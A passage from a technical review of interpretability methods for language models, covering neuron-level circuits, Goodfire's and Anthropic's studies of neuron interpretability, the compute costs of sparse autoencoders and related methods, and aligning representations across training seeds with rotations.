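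The attribution scores, which estimate each component's effect on m, fit this explanation. Scores inside the MLPs varied more than those of the output coordinates and included more extreme values, so the top few components accounted for more of the total. These top components were also spread fairly evenly across the layers, whereas the highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

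### A better way to choose the neurons

The first neuron circuits still needed somewhat more components than circuits made of autoencoder latents. Arora and colleagues had chosen components with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models and took ten backward passes in their set-up. They then switched to RelP, which takes one.

RelP runs the model normally, then treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants, which simplifies the gradients. A component's score is the change in its activation between the two paired sentences, multiplied by the gradient of m with respect to that activation.

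Llama's MLPs need one more correction because each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. Suppose these values are 3 and 2. Ignoring the constant factor, the activation is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which total 12, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradients through such products. Otherwise, the total attribution would double at every MLP along a path.

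With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with the autoencoders. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and the circuits count a neuron separately at each token, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the possible components. The researchers tested the circuits on the original model, so RelP's approximations affected only the choice of neurons.

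Neurons also had an advantage over MLP outputs when the circuit search used no paired sentences, and in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma models, neurons performed nearly as well as the autoencoders, and widening the smaller model's autoencoders from 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference.

The autoencoders in these experiments described MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues did not include transcoders, which recovered an MLP's own units much better than autoencoders did in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. Arora and colleagues similarly criticize Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders for not testing neurons selected by gradients. Their result is strong evidence that neurons match autoencoders on this task, but it doesn't settle how neurons compare with the best dictionaries.

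### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic had studied this question in one of its own models, using cross-layer transcoders, and found separate steps for Dallas, for Texas and for Austin.

Tracing the circuit in Llama gave 257 neurons. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of them and picked out 23 that fell into six groups similar to Anthropic's, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states in general. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

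These interventions show that some individual neurons have a clear and important role. But the researchers set aside 12 neurons in advance and chose the 23 by hand, and their explanation leaves out 91% of the circuit. The automated descriptions can also be unhelpful. In a circuit for subject-verb agreement, the description of one high-scoring neuron mentioned chemical production processes.

The number of connections is a bigger problem. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between those neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer, the circuit for closing quotation marks had nine connections. The tasks and models are very different, but a person could follow only the smaller circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too numerous to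 interpret easily, and they propose grouping and describing them automatically.

### Goodfire's three tests

A circuit for one task can't show what a neuron does in other contexts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies neurons across ordinary text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

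They first tested whether the model depends on many weak activations. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of expert activations and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many purposes a neuron serves. Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron can be misleading, because two texts may seem unrelated even though the model uses the neuron for the same purpose in both. They therefore traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons it affected, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for instance, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

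The last test was whether short descriptions could predict a neuron's behaviour. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers used in three ways:

- A judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
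- A model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most demanding because the description has to reproduce activations that the rest of the network can use. The writing test goes beyond the examples the agents could have found in the corpus. It shows that a description captures something that strongly activates the neuron, though the neuron could also respond to other things.

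The 95% figure is easier to overrate because random text rarely resembles the texts that activate a particular neuron, so a description that is too broad can still score well. Firing is also harder to predict when it is rare. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 of every 100 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its flags would be right.

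### One main job for each sign

Goodfire's study followed *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata that drew wide attention in October 2026. The essay discusses image classifiers that Cammarata had retrained and reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, although many also respond to a few closely related things, and that roughly 7% combine two related functions. He did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

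These numbers are far higher than earlier ones. In the one-layer model Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project Cammarata started the same year found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. The definitions of "interpretable" have also changed, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become.

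One important change is to count poles instead of neurons. In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. One Llama neuron in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Each pole counts as clean if it has one main function, even if the two functions are unrelated.

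Describing a neuron as having one role for each sign is reasonable, because we can tell from the sign which role is active. But it is also close to the smallest example of superposition, in which two unrelated features share one number with opposite signs. A high share of clean poles can therefore occur even if the neurons have some superposition.

Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to more related features during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original sequence. The first and last features would look unrelated without the intermediate step.

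The explanation is plausible, but people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Such a chain is much more convincing when researchers observe each step during training, as Cammarata says he has done, than when they reconstruct it from the finished neuron. He presents the broader view in his essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on a single cleanliness score.

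### Weak activations and unusual texts

The 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata argues that weaker activations mostly add related topics rather than arbitrary ones. When he looked more closely at small samples of strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

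Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They also found that their descriptions worked best where the model depended most on the neuron. These findings are a good reason to study strong activations first, but thousands of weak activations can also have a large combined effect.

The 2.9% rise in loss may also be significant, because small changes in loss can correspond to a lot of learning. In the 67-million-parameter model used to test VPD, the same percentage would raise the loss from 2.71 to 2.79. A rise to 2.84 matched that model's loss after about 27% of its training. The conversion would be different for Qwen.

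Results on ordinary text may not carry over to the cases where people most need an explanation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing Goodfire's methods on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, glitch tokens and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. These seem like the right tests for safety work, where a neuron's rare second mode could matter more than its main one.

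### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models, 17 dense (without separate experts) and six mixture-of-experts. The study measured how many of the most strongly activated neurons each model had to keep for each token to prevent loss from rising more than 2.9%.

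Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same pattern appeared in every dense family.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
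|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts are compatible with the circuits of about 200 neurons. An agreement circuit only has to account for a model's preference for one form of a verb, with everything else fixed at its average, whereas the 23-model study measured how many neurons a model needs to predict text in general. The study's counts are probably higher than necessary, because the strongest activations aren't always the most influential. A neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector and how later layers use it.

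The study is still a serious objection to the idea that neurons make a whole network easy to understand. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read them all for a single token. Larger models are proportionally sparser, but a full explanation of how they process a token is longer. The study leaves open whether individual neurons are interpretable, and inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate separately.

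### How much of the work does the router do?

Expert neurons might seem to respond to a single concept partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. If a router sends only legal text to one expert, a neuron there that responds to "party" would seem to be about contracts, even if it would also respond to the word in text about birthdays.

inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. The study then replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent cleanness in those two models came from the sorting.

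The descriptions are still correct, because the router is part of the model and an expert neuron never acts on tokens that go elsewhere. But this effect means that results from mixture-of-experts models may not apply to dense ones. The study does not yet include the check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity, so the effect could be smaller there.

Each layer of Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched when they removed weak activations. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons in the count, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together required keeping only 12% for the same loss. The model is still quite sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8% figure indicates.

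### What neurons write

A neuron can respond to many different inputs, but it always writes along the same vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied these output vectors. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs.

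The sign of the activation matters here too, because this neuron has an effect mainly when its activation is negative. It then adds a negative multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. An earlier automated description, based on what activates the neuron, didn't mention John.

To translate output vectors into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a given layer, the lens measures how small changes in the residual stream affect the final layer, then averages the resulting Jacobians over many texts. If J is this average, w is what the neuron adds and U is the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for tokens, the lens computes

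scores = U J w

The highest scores indicate which words the neuron tends to promote. With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, which is plausible given skip connections.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent related concepts, although researchers had taken the large number of neurons as a sign that facts are unreadable. The finding matches the Dallas example, where neurons for Texas and for capitals together lead to Austin.

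The lens's limits affect these results. Because it averages over many texts, it can hide a neuron whose effect changes with the context. Like ROTATE, it also works through the vocabulary, so it can miss neurons whose role has little to do with particular words. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

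A neuron that promotes only one thing in the model's output may also be less useful than it seems. For example, a neuron that promotes "John" could help detect password cracking, because John the Ripper is a password cracker, but it will raise false alarms on the Bible. In their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches based on keywords or similarity, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. This is a good result for a basis that needs no training, especially because sparse autoencoders had struggled against simple baselines in both detection and steering.

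### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Several groups have found interpretable neurons, but there are good reasons to think language models use superposition. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests both can be true. In a well-trained model whose capacity is nearly full, she expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

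She gives four reasons. First, superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Second, correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Third, compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the MLPs' 459,000 neurons all read from and write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, about 112 neurons per dimension. Fourth, VPD, which Linsefors helped to develop, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons.

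Her view would explain why circuits are much smaller inside the MLPs than at their outputs. It would also explain how sparse autoencoders can find more directions than the residual stream has dimensions while many neurons remain interpretable. Superposition in the residual stream could also be why the Local Interaction Basis failed on language models.

The argument does not explain how a model could store more facts than it has neurons. Facts may share neurons for more general concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found. For example, 50 neurons for states and 20 for attributes such as "capital" or "largest city" could together help to retrieve 1,000 facts. Each neuron would help to retrieve many facts but still have a single meaning.

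The evidence for this view is incomplete. VPD's count comes from a model with only four layers. A low count shows that the MLPs don't need more pieces than neurons, but each piece could still be spread over several neurons, as in the example of two features at 45 degrees to the axes. Some evidence also counts against the view. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported superposed combinations of neurons in early layers, and toy networks can learn to compute with overlapping features when those features are rare. Linsefors's view may therefore fit some layers better than others.

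Other researchers at Anthropic still start from polysemantic neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context. They also point out that interference weights, which can link units that never work together, would remain even with a perfect set of features, because everything still passes through the narrow residual stream.

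That would help explain why Arora and colleagues found a small set of neurons but needed so many connections between them. If Linsefors is right, researchers may not need to replace the neurons, but they would still need a way to tell which of their connections the model uses.

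## What the methods cost

The amount of computation each method needs is easiest to compare on a single model, here Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a multiplication and an addition), or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token for this model. Training takes about six per weight, because computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward run. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can sustain around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

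Researchers pay to find a basis, to run it on new text and to label the directions. A method that is cheap at one of these steps can be expensive at another.

### Finding a rotation

A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, one for each pair of axes, which is 4,950 for d = 100 and about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Baker's method computes the rotation with a matrix exponential, which takes on the order of d³ operations per step, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ for d = 4,096. Even if the exponential requires 20 matrix multiplications, a GPU finishes it in under a hundredth of a second.

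Jacobians are more expensive. One backward pass gives the gradient of one output, so a full Jacobian needs about one pass per output for every input sampled. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis of the Jacobian lens, gives the same count of d passes per prompt. With 128-token prompts and two operations per weight, the cost for Llama is

4,096 × 128 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ = 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per prompt

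A thousand prompts would take one GPU about six hours. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* considers the computation feasible even on frontier models.

A search for sparse Jacobians must also rotate each Jacobian at every step. This takes two matrix multiplications, and computing the gradients triples the number of operations to about 12d³, or 8.2 × 10¹¹. Finding one rotation shared by all 64 attention and MLP stages would take 5.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 370 GPU-hours, with 1,000 inputs at each of 10,000 steps. This estimate ignores effects between tokens, but it suggests that the computation Baker worried about is now feasible. The Local Interaction Basis's failure on language models is a better reason to doubt the approach.

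PCA and ICA take much less compute. Computing the covariance matrix of a million activation vectors takes 2 × 10⁶ × 4,096² = 3.4 × 10¹³ operations, or less than a second. An ICA pass over the same data takes about twice as much compute, so a thousand passes take a few minutes.

A Householder matrix takes only d numbers to specify, but it can only represent a reflection. Building an arbitrary rotation can take d reflections, which brings the count back to about d²/2. ROTATE needs only one reflection per channel, so Avrahamy and colleagues could process 5,000 neurons at once on one GPU. For Llama, this took 20 million free parameters instead of the 42 billion that arbitrary rotations would need.

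The method needs no activation data, and the paper reports that it takes 6.7 GPU-hours for one Llama layer, or about 214 for all 32. But the paper also reports that extracting one channel from each of 5,000 neurons takes 11 minutes. At that speed, extracting 50 channels from each of the layer's 14,336 neurons would take about 26 hours, so the method may need about four times as much compute as the first figure suggests.

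### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder with 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions has 131,072 latents. The encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 131,072 weights, which makes 1.07 billion in total for one layer. Training it on a billion tokens takes

6 × 1.07 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

or about 4.5 GPU-hours. Reported timings are consistent with an estimate of this size. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. A batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

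Producing the activations can take more compute than training on them. Running Llama on a billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, 2.5 times the figure above. One run can produce activations for every layer if there is room to store them. At four bytes per number, each layer takes up 16 terabytes per billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

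Collecting activations from the largest models takes substantial engineering. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes autoencoders that Goodfire trained on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire later moved on to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion. According to its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026), the activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them took about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours. Training the 1.07-billion-weight autoencoder on that many tokens would take about 13 GPU-hours, although Kimi's wider stream would need a larger autoencoder.

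### Covering a whole model

Autoencoders of this size for all 32 Llama layers would have 34 billion weights, four times as many as the model. Training each on 8 billion tokens would take about 1,100 GPU-hours.

Published suites are larger because they cover several sites, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Gemma Scope has over 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately, with hundreds of billions of weights. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Both comparisons imply roughly 6 × 10²² operations, about 40 times the Llama estimate.

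Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the Gemma Scope suite to Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder writes to its own layer and every later one, so the transcoder's size grows with the square of the number of layers. With 131,072 latents per layer, a cross-layer transcoder for Llama would have about 300 billion weights, compared with 34 billion for separate transcoders for each layer. In the technical paper for *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe code that skips inactive latents, so the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. But the weights still take up memory, and *Gemma Scope 2* includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million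 and 1 billion parameters.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Its listed widths imply about 253 billion weights in total, fewer than Gemma Scope 2 has. Alibaba Cloud reports that training used only half a billion tokens. By the rule of six, the suite took about 7.6 × 10²⁰ operations, around one-eightieth as many as the first Gemma Scope. A university group could run that much computation, though such short training may produce worse dictionaries.

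### What a larger dictionary buys

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how reconstruction error falls as a dictionary grows. They trained TopK autoencoders on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the results. With 50 active latents, it becomes

error = 1.68 × n^(−0.181) + 0.19

where n is the number of latents. An error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation vector.

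| Latents | Error that more latents would remove | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 16.8 million | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Limit of the formula | 0 | 0.19 |

Halving the removable error takes about 46 times as many latents. Larger dictionaries also need more training data. The number of tokens to convergence grows as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute per token grows in proportion to n, so total compute grows as about n^1.65, and halving the removable error takes about 550 times as much compute. The error falls faster with dictionary size when more latents are active, and more slowly for larger language models.

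The constant 0.19 may come from noise or from structure that sparse sums of directions describe poorly. Low error is not the goal in itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reach zero error without explaining anything, by giving every possible activation vector its own latent.

Some of the money also goes on latents that never fire. In Anthropic's autoencoder, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were active. OpenAI reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in a 16-million-latent autoencoder by using better initialisation and an extra loss term.

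Other work found similar or smaller gains from width. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents of 0.12 to 0.18 for text embeddings. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate curve to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders. Outside the earliest layers, extra latents helped most about five-sixths of the way through the model, the depth OpenAI chose for GPT-4. They helped less in the middle and final layers, so the GPT-4 curve probably overstates the gains for a whole model.

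Curvature, meaning how far the activations bend away from a flat surface, accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent across layers of the 9B model. In synthetic data, the number of local dimensions mostly determined how fast error fell, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest size tested, with almost none remaining for flat data. The Gemma exponents are rougher estimates because most layers had only two dictionary sizes and the larger dictionaries received twice as many training tokens.

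Lower error doesn't necessarily mean more features, either. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features that many latents can share, such as curves. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the error on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, extra latents pile up on common features, and a dictionary of size N finds a number of features proportional to

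N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large finds only four times as many features.

### Working on the weights

In parameter decomposition, if the number of rank-one pieces grows in proportion to the model's width d, their total size grows as d², as it does for a sparse autoencoder. But each training step runs the whole model, and the search for damaging combinations adds more runs.

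For Llama, one forward and backward run takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per billion tokens. Four such runs per step would take about as much compute as training autoencoders for all 32 layers on the same number of tokens. This estimate is low, because the pieces may contain more numbers than the original weights and the network that predicts their importance also needs training. The unsolved robustness problems seem at least as important as compute in explaining why the largest model decomposed with VPD has only 67 million parameters.

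Weight-sparse transformers are inefficient on ordinary GPU code, which takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the GPU does 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. Specialised code could skip many of the zeros when running the finished model, but training is harder to speed up because weights set to zero can become nonzero again.

Neurons cost almost nothing to prepare, since RelP finds the important ones for a prediction in a single backward pass.

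### Running the basis

An autoencoder has to compute every latent to determine which are active. For the Llama example, this takes 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 = 1.07 × 10⁹ operations per token, about 7% of the computation needed to run the model. Encoding all 32 layers takes about twice as much computation as running the model. At two bytes per weight, the autoencoders for all 32 layers would take up 69 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for Llama.

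Rotating the activations at all 32 layers takes as much compute as encoding one layer, and folding the rotation into the weights eliminates this extra compute. Using neurons requires no extra compute because the model already calculates their activations. Monitoring a single known direction takes one dot product per token, whichever method found it.

### Labelling the directions

Automated labelling can take as much compute as training. Suppose a language model with 100 billion active weights reads 2,000 tokens of examples to describe each latent. Labelling the 4.2 million latents in the Llama autoencoders would require reading 8.4 billion tokens, which takes 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. Training those autoencoders on 8 billion tokens each takes about the same number.

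Labeling Llama's 459,000 MLP neurons, with a separate description for each activation sign, would take 1.8 billion tokens. Labeling ROTATE's channels would take far more, because 50 channels per neuron make 23 million channels, even counting only the gate vectors. ROTATE takes relatively little compute to find directions, but labeling all of them would take more tokens than for any other method here.

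Checking a label can cost more than writing it. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because the test mostly measured whether it caught the cases where the latent fired. This problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where latents fire less often and are more specific. Detecting false positives means simulating the latent on a lot of text where it doesn't fire, which they found extremely expensive with GPT-4. They used a cheaper method that describes latents with short token patterns, which can't express abstract concepts.

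Researchers can avoid most of this expense by labelling only the latents they need. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the latents by their activation on that answer revealed one for Chinese text, and suppressing it fixed the problem. The other latents needed no labels. But this approach works only when researchers already have an example of the behaviour.

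In the table, d is the width of the residual stream, and the autoencoder row assumes a fixed number of latents per dimension.

| Method | Growth with width | Largest model reached | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and ICA | d² per activation vector | 2 billion parameters (ICA) | No more directions than dimensions |
| Rotation or LIB basis for sparse Jacobians | d² numbers, d³ operations per input | GPT-2 small | Dense, uninterpretable results on language models |
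| Distributed alignment search | d² numbers, d³ operations per step | 7 billion | Someone must propose the algorithm |
| ROTATE | d numbers per channel | 8 billion | Millions of channels to label |
| Sparse autoencoder | d² weights per layer | 1 trillion, at one layer | Remaining error, collecting activations, labelling |
| Cross-layer transcoder | d² × layers² weights | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | Memory |
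| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | About d² per matrix, with whole-model runs | 67 million | Robustness, repeated runs of the model |
| Weight-sparse transformer | d² per matrix, mostly spent on zeros | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Inefficient training of a new model |
| MLP neurons | Nothing to train | Trillions, in Cammarata's audits | Number of neurons and connections to explain |

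## Do directions carry over between seeds and architectures?

Finding and labelling directions in a large model takes a lot of work, and how much of it researchers can reuse on a new model depends on what the two models share. They may represent the same features, such as whether a text is in French. The same vectors may also work in both, so that a direction for French found in one model detects French in the other. The models may also use the same circuits, with matching parts that perform the same function. But two models that both represent French can do so along unrelated directions, and models with matching directions can still divide the computation differently among their attention heads and MLPs.

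The easiest comparison is between models that differ only in their seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the smallest change, so the similarity between these models is a rough upper limit on how similar models of different sizes or architectures are likely to be.

### Aligning two models with a rotation

Given the rotation symmetry of transformers, two seeds could store identical features along unrelated directions. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation that undoes this. Researchers run both models on the same tokens, subtract each model's average activation vector, and stack the results as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. They then choose the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

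|XR − Y|² = |X|² + |Y|² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

Here |X|² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes this trace as large as possible. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then

tr(RᵀXᵀY) = tr(ΣVᵀRᵀU)

The matrix VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is therefore largest when VᵀRᵀU is the identity, which gives

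R = UVᵀ

For example, suppose four tokens have the activation vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the other. XᵀY then has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), with singular values 8 and 2. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives R the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This R is a 90-degree rotation that maps the first model's vectors exactly onto the second's.

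### One autoencoder, several seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) used this alignment on two groups of transformers. The first group was two-layer models with 104,000 parameters, which tracked nested brackets. The second was nine Pythia language models with 70 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream. In each group, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed's activations and ran it on those of the other seeds.

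The main measure was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation vector. Without alignment, the autoencoder scored below 0 in most layers of the other Pythia models. Aligning each pair of models with a single rotation per layer raised the score to at least 0.85. In the bracket models, alignment gave scores of 0.97 to 0.99, even when the seeds shared no weights.

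McCann also measured whether each latent fired on the same tokens in both models. The table gives the range of averages across seven points in the Pythia residual stream.

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a latent's activations in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

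McCann fitted each rotation on one batch of activations and reports no test on separate data. Overfitting is probably not a serious problem, though, because a 512-dimensional rotation has only 130,816 free angles, while the Pythia dataset had 65,536 tokens, or about 34 million numbers per layer.

A bigger problem is that a high score after alignment may show only that the rotation matched up the directions along which the activations vary most. In a control on the bracket models, McCann gave the autoencoders random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and they still reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. The correlations between latents are better evidence about features. They rise clearly, so the two models share some structure, but at most points in the stream over half of the latents still behave quite differently.

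### A suspiciously good match

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared their decoder directions without any rotation. On average, a direction's best match in another Pythia seed had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, except in the final layer.

This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Cosine similarities between random directions in 512 dimensions are typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, and the best match among 4,096 random directions would be about 0.16. If two seeds stored the same features in randomly rotated streams, their unrotated directions should match no better than that. McCann suggests that the decoder directions match across seeds while the encoders read from a rotated stream. But the decoder directions have to add up to the activation vectors, so they should rotate with the stream too.

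The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and moved very little. McCann doesn't describe how they were initialised, but a common method would make this possible. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, start with an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder, and note that such an autoencoder reconstructs its input almost perfectly before any training. Training could then have adapted the encoders to each seed while the decoders kept most of their shared starting directions. A shared start would also explain why the match is so much better than the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between two autoencoders trained on a single model. Repeating the experiment with a different random start for each autoencoder would test this explanation.

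### How random is the rotation?

McCann argues that the rotation between two seeds is effectively a random one. The distance between a rotation and the identity satisfies

|R − I|² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The trace of a random rotation is close to 0, so for d = 512 the distance should be about 32. The Pythia rotations averaged 31.99, and their eigenvalues were spread out like those of random rotations. However, a matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place also has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. These two tests therefore can't show whether the models share axes in a different order.

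McCann's third test measures the distance from each rotation to the nearest reordering of the axes. The distance was 29.6, and McCann attributes the small drop from 32 to chance.

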